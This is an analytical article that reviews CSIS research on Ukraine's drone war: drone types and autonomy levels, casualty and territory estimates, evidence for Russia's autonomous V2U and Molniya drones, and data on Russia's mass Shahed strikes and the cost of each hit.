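# CSIS analysts on Ukraine's drone war and AI-enabled autonomous warfare

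## What kind of war do the CSIS analysts describe, and on what evidence?

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to depend on drones and now use millions of them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit research institute in Washington, has published many reports on the war. CSIS takes no specific policy positions, so the judgments in those reports are their authors' own.

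Three groups of CSIS authors matter here. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Wadhwani AI Center, studies artificial intelligence and unmanned systems on both sides of the war. Bondar earlier advised Ukraine's government on defence and innovation, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab, which has analysed Russia's missile and drone strikes and, according to CSIS, applies data science and machine learning to the study of war. Seth Jones, president of the Defense and Security Department and a former Pentagon official, writes with Riley McCabe on the course of the war and its costs. All three groups were still publishing in the second half of 2026, according to CSIS's *Ukraine War* page.

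Bondar's and Jones's reports end with nearly identical notices that general support to CSIS paid for the work, with no direct sponsorship. Neither notice lists the donors who gave that support.

### Drones, jamming and autonomy

The typical weapon of the front line is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot watches its camera feed through goggles. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Bondar put its price at $200 to $1,000 and its usual range at 5 to 15 kilometres. Most FPV drones fly into their targets, but soldiers can turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing its attachments. Larger multi-rotor drones, which began as crop sprayers, drop bombs and return.

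The main example of a one-way attack drone is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian unmanned systems who spoke at the same event, put its range at several hundred to more than 1,500 kilometres and its price between $20,000 and $70,000. A missile with that range would once have cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The war also involves explosive boats, interceptor drones that chase Shaheds, and ground robots that mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers.

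Nearly all of these drones depend on a radio link to an operator. Electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of radio and satellite signals, attacks that link, and a drone that loses it usually crashes or drifts off course. One crude but effective remedy is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it. Manufacturers say the cable can run for up to 40 or 50 kilometres, but its weight reduces the amount of explosive the drone can carry. The other remedy is onboard software that can do some of the operator's work.

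The levels of autonomy differ in how much of that work the software does. Under remote control, a pilot flies the drone all the way to impact. Under partial autonomy, software takes over individual tasks. For instance, automatic target recognition marks possible targets in the video, and last-mile navigation flies the final approach after the operator has confirmed the target, so jamming around the target matters much less. A fully autonomous weapon, as the US Defense Department defines it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Bondar found only partial autonomy on the battlefield. A year later, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judged that Russia had likely fielded a fully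 autonomous drone.

People still do most of the work along the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (June 2026), Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike: a pilot for each drone involved, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

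Drone numbers have grown very fast. Bendett said Russia began the invasion with about 2,000 drones and probably used up to 4 million in 2024, compared with about 1.5 million for Ukraine. Bondar puts Ukraine's 2024 output at nearly 2 million. According to Bondar and Mande, by mid-2026 Ukraine was fielding around 400 types of drone and using hundreds of thousands of drones a month. That fits retired US general David Petraeus's remark, in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, May 18–26, 2026* (2026), that one side alone uses 10,000 a day.

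Bondar and Mande also write that drones now conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. They do not explain how the missions were counted, and the figure measures missions, not hits. Bondar's interviewees estimated in 2025 that a drone without autonomous navigation reaches its target only 10 to 20 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is therefore good evidence of how heavily both armies use drones for strikes, but weaker evidence of how much of the damage drones cause.

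### Jones's war of attrition

Jones and McCabe describe a war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down by killing its soldiers and destroying its equipment, with heavy losses and little movement of the front. Russia turned to attrition after the fast campaign it launched in February 2022 failed to topple the government in Kyiv. Jones and McCabe have tallied Russia's losses in three CSIS papers: *Russia’s Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* (June 2025), *Russia’s Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026) and *Russian Blood and Treasure* (July 2026).

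| Count up to | Russian casualties | Russian dead | Ukrainian casualties | Ukrainian dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 950,000 | 200,000–250,000 | 400,000 | 60,000–100,000 |
| December 2025 | nearly 1.2 million | 275,000–325,000 | 500,000–600,000 | 100,000–140,000 |
| June 2026 | about 1.4 million | 400,000–450,000 | 525,000–625,000 | 125,000–150,000 |

"Casualties" means killed and wounded in the first row, and also includes the missing in the other two. Jones and McCabe write that no major power has suffered anything close to Russia's losses in any war since 1945. They put Russian casualties in 2026 at 30,000 to 34,000 a month, compared with about 27,000 new recruits.

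Russian forces have advanced slowly. Jones and McCabe measure the speed of an offensive by dividing the straight-line distance the front moved by the number of days. The July 2026 brief gives averages of about 50 metres a day towards Kostiantynivka, 70 towards Pokrovsk and 90 towards Sloviansk. French and British troops on the Somme in 1916 averaged 80. Ukraine's most significant counterattack of 2026, near Oleksandrivka, also averaged about 90, so slow advances are not unique to the Russian army. In 2022, before the front hardened, Russian columns approached Kyiv at 3,000 to almost 7,000 metres a day.

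These averages depend a good deal on which offensive is chosen and how the distance is measured. The January brief opens with a range of 15 to 70 metres a day for Russia's "most prominent" offensives, but Jones and McCabe later report that Russian troops near Huliaipole had recently advanced 297 metres a day. In June 2025 they wrote that Russian forces had advanced 60 kilometres beyond Avdiivka by that April. In January 2026 they put the same advance at just under 50 kilometres, though this figure covered nine more months. They do not explain the change, which nearly halves the average speed. For the historical comparisons, according to the endnotes of CSIS's 2025 brief, they chose offensives in which the attacker advanced without full surprise or control of the air, and left out a much larger number that they had consulted. The Russian advance is still slow, but a ranking such as "slower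 than the Somme" is less exact than it sounds.

Estimates of territorial change also differ slightly. Jones and McCabe report that Russia lost more ground than it took in both April and May 2026, about 400 square kilometres net. Data from DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping group, show a Russian gain of 3 square miles (about 8 square kilometres) between 5 May and 2 June, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, June 26–July 2, 2026* (2026). Russia held some 118,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, so by either estimate the front had almost stopped moving.

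The two 2026 briefs no longer include an equipment count, so the best figures are older. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Russia lost roughly 1,900 tanks and more than 3,000 infantry fighting vehicles. Over the whole war to that point, it had lost between two and five fighting vehicles for each one Ukraine lost. The data come from Oryx, a group that records only losses confirmed by a photograph or video. Jones and McCabe concede that this biases the count, and assume that the bias is the same for both armies and constant over time.

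Jones and McCabe also don't estimate the war's total financial cost to Russia. They cite signs of economic strain: growth of 0.6 percent in 2025, shrinking manufacturing, and about half the state budget going to the armed forces, arms production, domestic security and debt service. They add that the economy has not buckled.

### How firm are the casualty figures?

Jones and McCabe draw on estimates by the British Ministry of Defence, lists of dead soldiers that the Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC compile by name, and interviews with officials. In *Seth G. Jones*, an interview with Alpaut for Radio Free Europe, Jones said the team had spoken with governments and intelligence services from over a dozen countries. He argued that the estimates exceed the lists of names because the Kremlin hides deaths. Russia last gave a figure in September 2022, when it admitted 5,937 dead, according to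 The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses US Study on Ukraine War Casualties* (2026). By February 2026 an independent tally of verified deaths had passed 200,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Verified Russian Deaths in Ukraine War Exceed 200K, Independent Tally Shows* (2026).

The most useful criticism comes from Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet that makes its own estimates from inheritance records. Its *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) finds the January figure for Russian deaths roughly in line with its own estimate of about 300,000 by the end of 2025. The figure for the wounded is harder to check, because they appear on no list of names and Jones and McCabe do not explain how they arrived at it. Meduza also suspects that the count of Ukrainian dead is too low. UALosses, a volunteer database, listed 87,000 Ukrainians killed and 85,900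 missing. A total of 100,000 to 140,000 dead is therefore plausible only if about half of the missing are alive and the database includes every known death, whereas Russian lists include 50 to 60 percent.

The July figures also imply a sharp rise in the share of Russian casualties who died, which the brief does not explain. Between the December and June counts, Russian casualties rise by about 200,000 and deaths by 125,000. Taken literally, six in ten of the new casualties died, up from about one in four earlier. Perhaps drones now prevent so many evacuations that far more of the wounded die. Or Jones and McCabe may have reclassified some missing soldiers as dead, which would raise deaths without changing total casualties.

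Meduza's research makes the second possibility plausible. In *Western analysts say Russia is on track to losing 50,000 soldiers* (2026), Meduza reports that Russian courts have been declaring missing soldiers dead in bulk since late 2024, with some 90,000 cases opened by late 2025. Men who vanished in 2022 or 2023 therefore enter the records as new losses. The article does not name CSIS. After correcting for the backlog, Meduza puts current Russian deaths at no more than about 600 a day, and permanent losses, which include the badly wounded, at about 27,000 a month. That happens to equal the recruitment figure Jones and McCabe use. By Meduza's estimates, then, the Russian army is holding its size, because most of the wounded return to the front.

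The claim that Russia now loses nearly eight soldiers for each Ukrainian is even less certain. The ratio matches the increase between the last two counts, which was 200,000 casualties for Russia and 25,000 for Ukraine. But each Ukrainian estimate is a range 100,000 wide, so a difference of 25,000 between them could easily be noise. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, July 13–20, 2026* (2026) records that Christopher Cavoli, a former NATO commander, spoke in July 2026 of 600,000 dead, 450,000 of them Russian. Those figures are exactly the upper ends of the ranges CSIS had published two weeks before, so Cavoli may have been repeating the estimate rather than confirming it independently.

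There seems to be good evidence that Russia has lost several hundred thousand dead, and far more men than Ukraine, but the monthly trend and the exact ratio do not seem well supported.

### How much is due to drones?

Jones and McCabe have given drones more weight with each brief. In 2025 they blamed Russia's losses on infantry attacks on foot, Russian commanders' failure to coordinate long-range fire with movement, and Ukraine's layered defences of trenches, mines, artillery and drones. By July 2026 they described a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres wide in which drones make any movement dangerous, and they cited, without adopting, estimates that drones inflict over 90 percent of Russian casualties. They also attributed the jump in the casualty ratio largely to Ukrainian drones, but that argument depends on the weakest of their numbers.

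The CSIS analysts say drones are only part of the reason nobody can mass enough troops and armour to break through. They also cite minefields, fortifications, shelling and Russian methods. Russian headquarters send small, often badly trained squads forward to draw fire, then aim artillery, FPV drones and glide bombs at any Ukrainian positions that open fire. Corruption, low morale and poor coordination between branches make matters worse.

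The analysts' figures allow a rough test of the causes, though they do not use them this way. In 2023, the year before Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones, its army advanced 90 metres a day against heavily fortified Russian lines, no faster than the offensives of 2026. In the summer of 2024, when both sides had plenty of drones, Ukrainian troops surprised weakly prepared defenders in Russia's Kursk region and advanced 1,250 metres a day. Two cases are weak evidence, and there were surely fewer drones on the Kursk border than in Donetsk. Still, the cases suggest that prepared defences were enough to stall an attack before drones saturated the front, and that drones have since made attacking far more deadly.

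### Three kinds of evidence

Bondar's 2025 study of Ukraine draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. For the 2026 study of Russia, Bondar followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and checked them against official documents and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. Of the three methods, Bondar's is the best for learning how a device works and how a unit uses it. Its weakness is that most of the performance figures come from people who build, sell or depend on the weapons.

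The Futures Lab uses the Ukrainian Air Force's reports of how many missiles and drones Russia launched and how many the defenders stopped. These reports provide a long numerical record, which interviews cannot, but they come from the force responsible for stopping the drones.

Jones and McCabe cover the widest range of evidence, from deaths to square kilometres of territory, but nobody outside CSIS can reproduce their casualty estimates from what they have published. They interviewed American, European and Ukrainian officials, and the Air Force reports are also Ukrainian. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The main exception is the Telegram channels Bondar uses, where Russian engineers talk to each other.

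## How autonomous are the drones, according to Kateryna Bondar?

Bondar's assessment has changed since 2025. The main claims in CSIS's March 2025 report on Ukraine are that the Ukrainian military wants to replace its soldiers in direct combat with machines, and that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". By the summer of 2026, Bondar was describing Russian drones that select their own targets.

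The first claim is easy to believe because Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and little time to train them. The aim was not in any formal strategy, but the commanders and manufacturers Bondar interviewed shared it so widely that it already guided what the army bought. Ukrainian leaders have since stated it openly. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, said that robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. In September he launched an "Army of Robots" initiative with the same purpose, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*.

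The second claim depends on a strict definition of "autonomous". Ukrainian law doesn't define autonomy, and Ukrainian soldiers often use "autonomous" for any unmanned machine. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, without infantry, against Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines. Bondar describes the attack as the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated the machines by remote control. Soldiers stayed out of the line of fire but still made the decisions, and the attack may not have needed fewer of them.

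In April 2026 Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position by themselves for the first time. Experts saw the announcement as mainly a PR move, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026).

### What the software did in 2025

Bondar found that AI does separate parts of the work, starting with intelligence. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, takes in tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day, far more than analysts can review. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained software to spot Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. After Russian troops withdrew from northern Ukraine, there was little for those cameras to record, so the team switched to drone footage, in which objects are smaller and the angle keeps changing.

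Several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, proved more accurate than a single large one. The team tests them on images not used in training, including pictures of camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets. In live use, the software helps rank the video streams so that analysts see footage of fighting before footage of empty fields. People still did most of the classifying and logging.

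Zvook, a network of microphones, detects drones and missiles that fly too low for radar to track well. Its software filters out cars, birds and voices, identifies the type of aircraft, and usually puts the result on the Delta map within 12 seconds. Each station costs about $500. The microphones emit no signal that could give away their position, so Ukrainian crews can leave many radars off until Zvook raises an alarm. The network covered about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly 3 percent of Ukraine. Bondar gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent but doesn't say how many aircraft Zvook misses, and misses matter more when the radars are off.

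Automatic target recognition does a similar job on board the drone, classifying each possible target as a person, a truck or a tank, for example, and tracking it from frame to frame. Bondar puts its average range in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres. It is less clear how well the software copes with deception, because Bondar credits it with countering decoys and camouflage in one passage but lists both among its most pressing problems in another. The classes are also crude. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, recognises infantry and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. The label "minivan" doesn't show who is inside, so someone still has to judge whether the vehicle is a legitimate target.

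Last-mile navigation takes over when the drone is close to its target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with it. Even when the link works, the picture may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit. With last-mile navigation, the pilot only has to confirm the target before the drone enters the jammed area. The drone will probably hit a tank, though not necessarily where the armour is weakest.

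Ukraine's long-range strike drones reverse this division of work between operator and software. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steers the final approach. In both cases people chose the target, so neither drone was an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

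### Does autonomous navigation really quadruple the hit rate?

According to CSIS's March 2025 report, autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of success from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Operators at the front gave Bondar two other baseline success rates, 10–15 percent for most cheap FPV missions and 30–50 percent for highly skilled pilots. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected number of drones per hit is 1 divided by that chance.

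| Without autonomous navigation | Success rate | Drones per hit | Gain from a rise to 70–80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondar's main estimate | 10–20% | 5–10 | 3.5–8 times |
| Most FPV missions | 10–15% | 6.7–10 | 4.7–8 times |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1.4–2.7 times |

With autonomous navigation, a hit takes about 1.3 drones. This agrees with Bondar's statement that units can now use one or two drones per target instead of the eight or nine they used to need, since eight drones per hit means a success rate of about 12 percent. But one figure may be the other in different units, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

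Bondar also writes that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed, which is the bottom of the range that the percentages imply. Their midpoints give a fivefold gain. The success rate with the software is only about double that of highly skilled pilots without it. Much of the software's value therefore comes from letting beginners outperform experts, after training that Bondar says takes between 30 minutes and a day.

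More importantly, Bondar doesn't define success, or say whether the count starts at launch or when the pilot locks on to a target. Some drones crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target. If half of the drones launched got as far as locking on, and 75 percent of those hit, the success rate per launch would be 37.5 percent, two and a half times the old rate of 15 percent. A hit may also only disable a tank that a skilled pilot could have destroyed by aiming at a weak spot.

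The figures come from interviews, some of them with manufacturers. Bondar writes that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but she cites no field trial or mission log. The low starting rate is probably more reliable than the high one, since it matches what operators at the front said. A fair test would measure success from launch and compare drones with and without the software, flown by the same units against the same kinds of target.

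The software would be worth buying even if the gain were much smaller. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a last-mile module that costs about $50 to $100. A $100 module adds 20 percent to the price of a $500 drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15 percent to more than 18 percent.

Even so, Ukraine had only begun to buy such drones. In 2024 it started purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's output. Units may have had more, because The Fourth Law was already working with dozens of manufacturers. Bondar and Mande write in a CSIS brief that target recognition and navigation assistance were routine in Ukraine by June 2026, but they don't give a number.

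### The V2U

In an April 2026 report, Bondar writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which comes in attack and reconnaissance versions.

Bondar doubts some Russian claims about drone autonomy. The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had ever fielded one. Another company, ZALA Aero, reported that its Lancet attack drone had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that a human pilot had probably steered the final approach.

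Part of the evidence for the V2U's autonomy comes from wrecks that Ukrainian forces recovered in 2025. Those from June and July contained modems for mobile phone networks, which an operator could have used to stay in contact. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried a computer capable of running object-recognition software, and the V2U reportedly uses a neural network trained to recognize vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

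The rest of the evidence comes from how the drones behave. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and when air defences knock one out, the others take evasive action and regroup. Bondar suggests that they recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked.

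The missing modems are good evidence that nobody was steering the later drones. They don't prove that software chose the targets, because a drone without a link can also fly to a location entered before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The May 2025 attack is the best evidence that the drones chose their own targets, but they still had modems then, so an operator could have redirected the group. Bondar's evidence that the drones had no operator and the evidence that they chose their own targets therefore come from different versions of the V2U, and "likely" is about the strongest word they support. In the introduction to the same report, Bondar omits "likely" and writes that fully autonomous weapons have emerged on the battlefield.

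Bondar writes that Russia keeps developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, but the case study gives no figures for the dead or wounded.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Stronger evidence has since come from another drone, the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that volunteers first built in garages. In April Bondar had described its software as basic, saying that after an operator locked on to a target, it followed a moving shape without recognising what the shape was.

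On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the explosion. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and the Molniyas had no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts examined the drone's unencrypted computer and found terrain images for navigation and code that listed the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these included propane tanks.

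In this case, the evidence for the missing radio link, the targeting software and the attack all concerns the same drone, unlike the evidence for the V2U. The account of the code still comes from Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters the wrecks of two similar drones, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. This claim is compatible with the casualties mentioned in April if those earlier victims survived or nobody documented their deaths. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, likewise reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

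A person had still chosen the petrol station, and the software was meant to pick the exact target there. But the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, so the three victims seem to have died because of a navigation failure rather than because the software selected them. Human control did not protect them either, since a person had sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

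Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If the tests go well, the software could spread quickly because Russia already uses Molniyas in large numbers. According to Bondar, it used about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

### Has anyone fielded a fully autonomous drone?

In CSIS's June 2026 brief, Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone. Later in the brief, however, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

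Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. Bondar and Mande describe genuine autonomy as the ability to take a goal, plan a route, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. The American definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that the weapon select and attack targets by itself once activated. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would meet the American definition but would lack end-to-end autonomy, because a person chose its destination.

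However, Bondar and Mande don't draw this distinction. They call the V2U "fully autonomous" right after saying that nobody has fielded true autonomy, and they omit the "likely" that appeared in April. Their claim that Russia is fielding such systems appears in a passage urging the United States to start experimenting now, and a firmer claim strengthens that argument. On the evidence so far, Russia has probably used drones that select their own targets near a place a person chose, but it is not clear how often.

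### Ukraine's own tests and the human in the loop

In CSIS's March 2025 report, Bondar wrote that Ukrainian operators decided whether to attack and could override the software. But an override needs a working radio link, and last-mile navigation exists because that link often fails. Once jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer call off an attack on a target they have confirmed.

Some of the companies Bondar interviewed wanted to make drones more autonomous. ZIR's developers were working towards drones that search a zone and attack whatever targets they find. The Fourth Law hoped that a pilot would eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Quantum Systems, a German supplier of reconnaissance drones, insisted that people should make the final decision.

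Ukraine may have tested drones that attack without human approval before Bondar's report appeared. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, retells an account that the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to New Scientist. He said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut, drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked without approval. Destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyy said that this was a test and that the system had not been put into use. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the story and officially fields no such weapons, as Small Wars Journal (2026) points out.

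The story is weak evidence because it comes from the man who supplied the technology, and other weapons on the battlefield could have caused the damage. The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the one around Bakhmut took place in 2023, three years earlier. If the story is true, "not yet present on the battlefield" was slightly too strong, although a single test is far from regular use.

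The evidence for more recent tests is better. In July 2026, Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were running tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of AI that selects targets independently, according to Meduza, which adds that there were no reports of deaths. Ukrainian military officials still maintain that people decide when to use lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*.

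In ordinary use, a person still seems to approve each Ukrainian attack, but the drone now does more on its own after that approval. A pilot using remote control can turn the drone away at the last second, while a pilot using last-mile navigation chooses a vehicle and may then be unable to change course. In the Crimean tests, software also chooses the vehicle.

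## What do the Futures Lab's data show about Russia's mass drone strikes?

The V2U is rare compared with the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukraine by the thousand each month. Jensen and Yasir Atalan, deputy director of the Futures Lab, argue that Russia uses these drones to wear civilians down until Kyiv accepts its terms. Their data are good evidence that the campaign grew enormously, but weaker evidence of its purpose.

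### What the dataset records

The Futures Lab's data come from the Ukrainian Air Force's daily social media posts, which list each type of weapon separately. Petro Ivaniuk, a Ukrainian researcher, compiles the posts into a public dataset that begins in late September 2022. According to CSIS's *Russian Firepower Strike Tracker*, the Futures Lab has verified that the dataset matches the official numbers. That rules out copying errors but not false reports. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ukrainian War Tracker* uses the same posts, so it can't independently confirm the numbers. According to that tracker, no other primary source publishes results consistently.

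In CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* (February 2025), Atalan and Jensen acknowledge that Ukraine may have reasons to exaggerate or conceal information. They also lack precise launch sites and targets, as well as exact times for most attacks. Without those times, the data can't show whether drones and missiles launched on the same day arrived together, as a salvo is meant to.

The Futures Lab seems to count any drone that Ukraine did not report stopping as a hit, though some of those drones must miss. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war, counted 722 drones that got past Ukraine's defences in April 2026, but only 595 targets hit. A drone counts as stopped if jamming sends it off course. In the podcast transcript *Analyzing Missile Attacks in Ukraine* (CSIS, 2025), Jensen said the lab had changed its chart's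 label from "interception" to "neutralization" after noticing how many Shaheds were being hit by electronic attacks.

Decoys cause a bigger problem, because the dataset puts nearly all one-way attack drones, including cheaper models and decoys, under the label "Shahed-136/131". About 40 percent of the drones Russia launched in October 2025 were decoys, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X*. Suppose 20 percent of all drones got through that month. The official count would not show how many of those were armed. If decoys got through as often as armed drones, 20 percent of the armed drones got through, or 12 percent of all launches. If Ukraine stopped every decoy, a third of the armed drones got through, or 20 percent of all launches.

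The lab has also misread its own data at least once. In *Assessing Russian Firepower Strikes in Ukraine* (CSIS, October 2024), Jensen and Atalan reported a lull of only 12 launches in September 2024 and suggested that Russia had run low on stocks or that Ukrainian strikes had hurt it. Their data ended on 1 September, so the September figure covered a single day. In *Drone Saturation* (CSIS, May 2025), they identified that month as the start of the war's steepest rise in drone launches.

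### How much the campaign grew

Weekly Shahed launches rose from about 130 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months. In *Russia's Massed Strikes* (September 2025), Jensen and Atalan distinguish daily attacks from salvos, the larger coordinated waves. In 2022, Russia launched a salvo roughly once a month, typically with about 100 weapons. By 2025, it was launching an average of nearly 370 weapons every eight days. That averages about 3 weapons a day in 2022 and 46 in 2025. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (July 2025) gave a lower 2025 average of nearly 300 weapons per salvo, or about 37 a day.

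Russia launched around 55,000 drones and just under 2,000 missiles in 2025, an average of 156 a day. Salvos accounted for only about 30 percent of the total, and the rest came on other days.

In CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (November 2025), Atalan, Erik Tiersten-Nyman and Jensen count about 5,300 drones, 74 cruise missiles and 148 ballistic missiles that Russia launched in October 2025, up from 1,900, 42 and 33 a year earlier. The share of drones getting through had risen from under 10 percent earlier in the war to nearly 20 percent.

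The best monthly series for 2026 comes from Marcus Welsch, a German data analyst who has also written with the Futures Lab. His *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (2026) reports a peak of around 7,500 drones in May, followed by a decline. November figures come from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones not stopped |
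|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 5,300 | about 80% | about 1,060 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | about 570 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82.3% | 1,137 |

Welsch counts attacks on civilian targets and Owl Insight counts night attacks, so their figures are not perfectly comparable. Owl Insight lists more missiles shot down than launched, which makes its missile figures unusable. Still, Ukraine seems to have halved the number of drones getting through by June and lost that gain by November.

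The main reason is probably the jet engine, which about 44 percent of November's drones had. From 22 to 28 November, Ukraine stopped 77.4 percent of jet-powered Shaheds and 91 percent of other drones, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). A jet drone was therefore about two and a half times as likely to get through, although the slower drones include decoys.

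It is less clear whether bigger salvos overwhelm the defences. In their February 2025 study, Atalan and Jensen found that a weapon's speed and type predicted interception much better than the number launched. The number mattered mainly in attacks of over 150 weapons, and the variety of models launched in a day made no significant difference. Yet Jensen said in the podcast three months later that mixing weapons does help them get through, and *The New Salvo War* treats the mix as central to Russia's method. The study's regression used data up to October 2024, before Russia sent 500 drones in a night, so it can't settle the question for attacks of that size.

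Drones also account for a smaller share of the damage than of the launches. Welsch estimates that drones carried 28 percent of the explosive weight that got past the defences in July 2026, down from about 40 percent in 2025. Missiles made up 7 percent of the weapons launched in July 2026.

The Futures Lab's latest missile figures are unreliable. In CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (August 2026), Jensen and Atalan write that Russia had fired 167 ballistic missiles since January and that Ukraine had stopped 10.2 percent of them. Welsch counts 217 in June and July alone, and puts the interception rate at 28 percent in July. Jensen and Atalan also write that the interception rate dropped by over 200 percent, but a rate can't fall by more than 100 percent. They are surely right, though, that Ukraine stops a far smaller share of ballistic missiles than of drones.

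### What a hit costs

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* (February 2025) explains why Russia would rely on a weapon that Ukraine usually stops. Neil Hollenbeck, Jensen and four graduate students calculate the cost per hit by dividing a drone's price, which they assume is $35,000, by the share of drones that reach a target. About 10 percent got through between September 2022 and December 2024, so each hit cost about $350,000. The Kh-22 cruise missile got through 94.6 percent of the time but cost around $1 million per hit, which may have been the lowest cost per hit among the missiles.

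The result is fairly robust to the drone's price. Estimates between $20,000 and $80,000 per drone give $200,000 to $800,000 per hit, still less than with the missile. The result depends much more on the interception rate. At October 2025's rate, a hit cost only $175,000. But CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (September 2026), by Bondar and Nicole Errera, reports that Ukraine stopped 97 percent of these drones in May 2024. At that rate, a hit cost nearly $1.2 million, more than with the Kh-22. Good defences can therefore remove the drone's cost advantage. The jet models probably cost more than $35,000 each, so they need a separate calculation.

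Interceptors are expensive by comparison. A Patriot PAC-3 costs over $3 million, and a missile for NASAMS, another Western air defence system, costs slightly over $1 million. Hollenbeck and colleagues estimate that firing a NASAMS missile at a drone loses over $600,000, apparently by subtracting the $350,000 cost of a hit. But the missile destroys one drone worth $35,000, so the gap in spending is closer to $1 million. Stopping nine out of ten drones with NASAMS missiles would cost $9 million, against $350,000 for the ten drones. Ukraine avoids much of this expense by using machine guns and jamming. Hollenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their data are too coarse to calculate the defence's actual cost.

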